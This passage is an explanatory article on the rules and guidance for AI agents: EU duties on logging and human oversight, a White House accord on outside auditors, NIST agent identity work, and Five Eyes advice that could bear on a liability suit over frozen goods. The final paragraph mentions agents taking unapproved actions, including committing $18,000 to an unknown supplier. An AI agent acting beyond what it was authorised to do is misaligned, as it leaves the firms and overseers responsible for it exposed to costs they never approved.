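An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the dates when the EU duties take effect, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties include keeping logs and allowing human oversight, and they apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They probably don't cover an agent that restocks soap.

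The White House accord covers AI developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Good audits might reveal weak monitoring inside those companies, but the retailer won't learn from them who runs a supplier's agent.

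NIST's work could provide some safeguards, though it is at an early stage. In mid-November, NIST was still inviting comments on *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and had yet to publish a draft description of the project. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards.

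Advice can still affect what firms have to pay. If the retailer sued over the frozen goods, a court might ask whether each company had taken reasonable care, and it could use published guidance to help decide what that means. The Five Eyes agencies advise firms to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice on 11 August, after an agent took an action that nobody had approved. A firm that let its agents commit $18,000 to an unknown supplier might struggle to argue that it had followed this advice.
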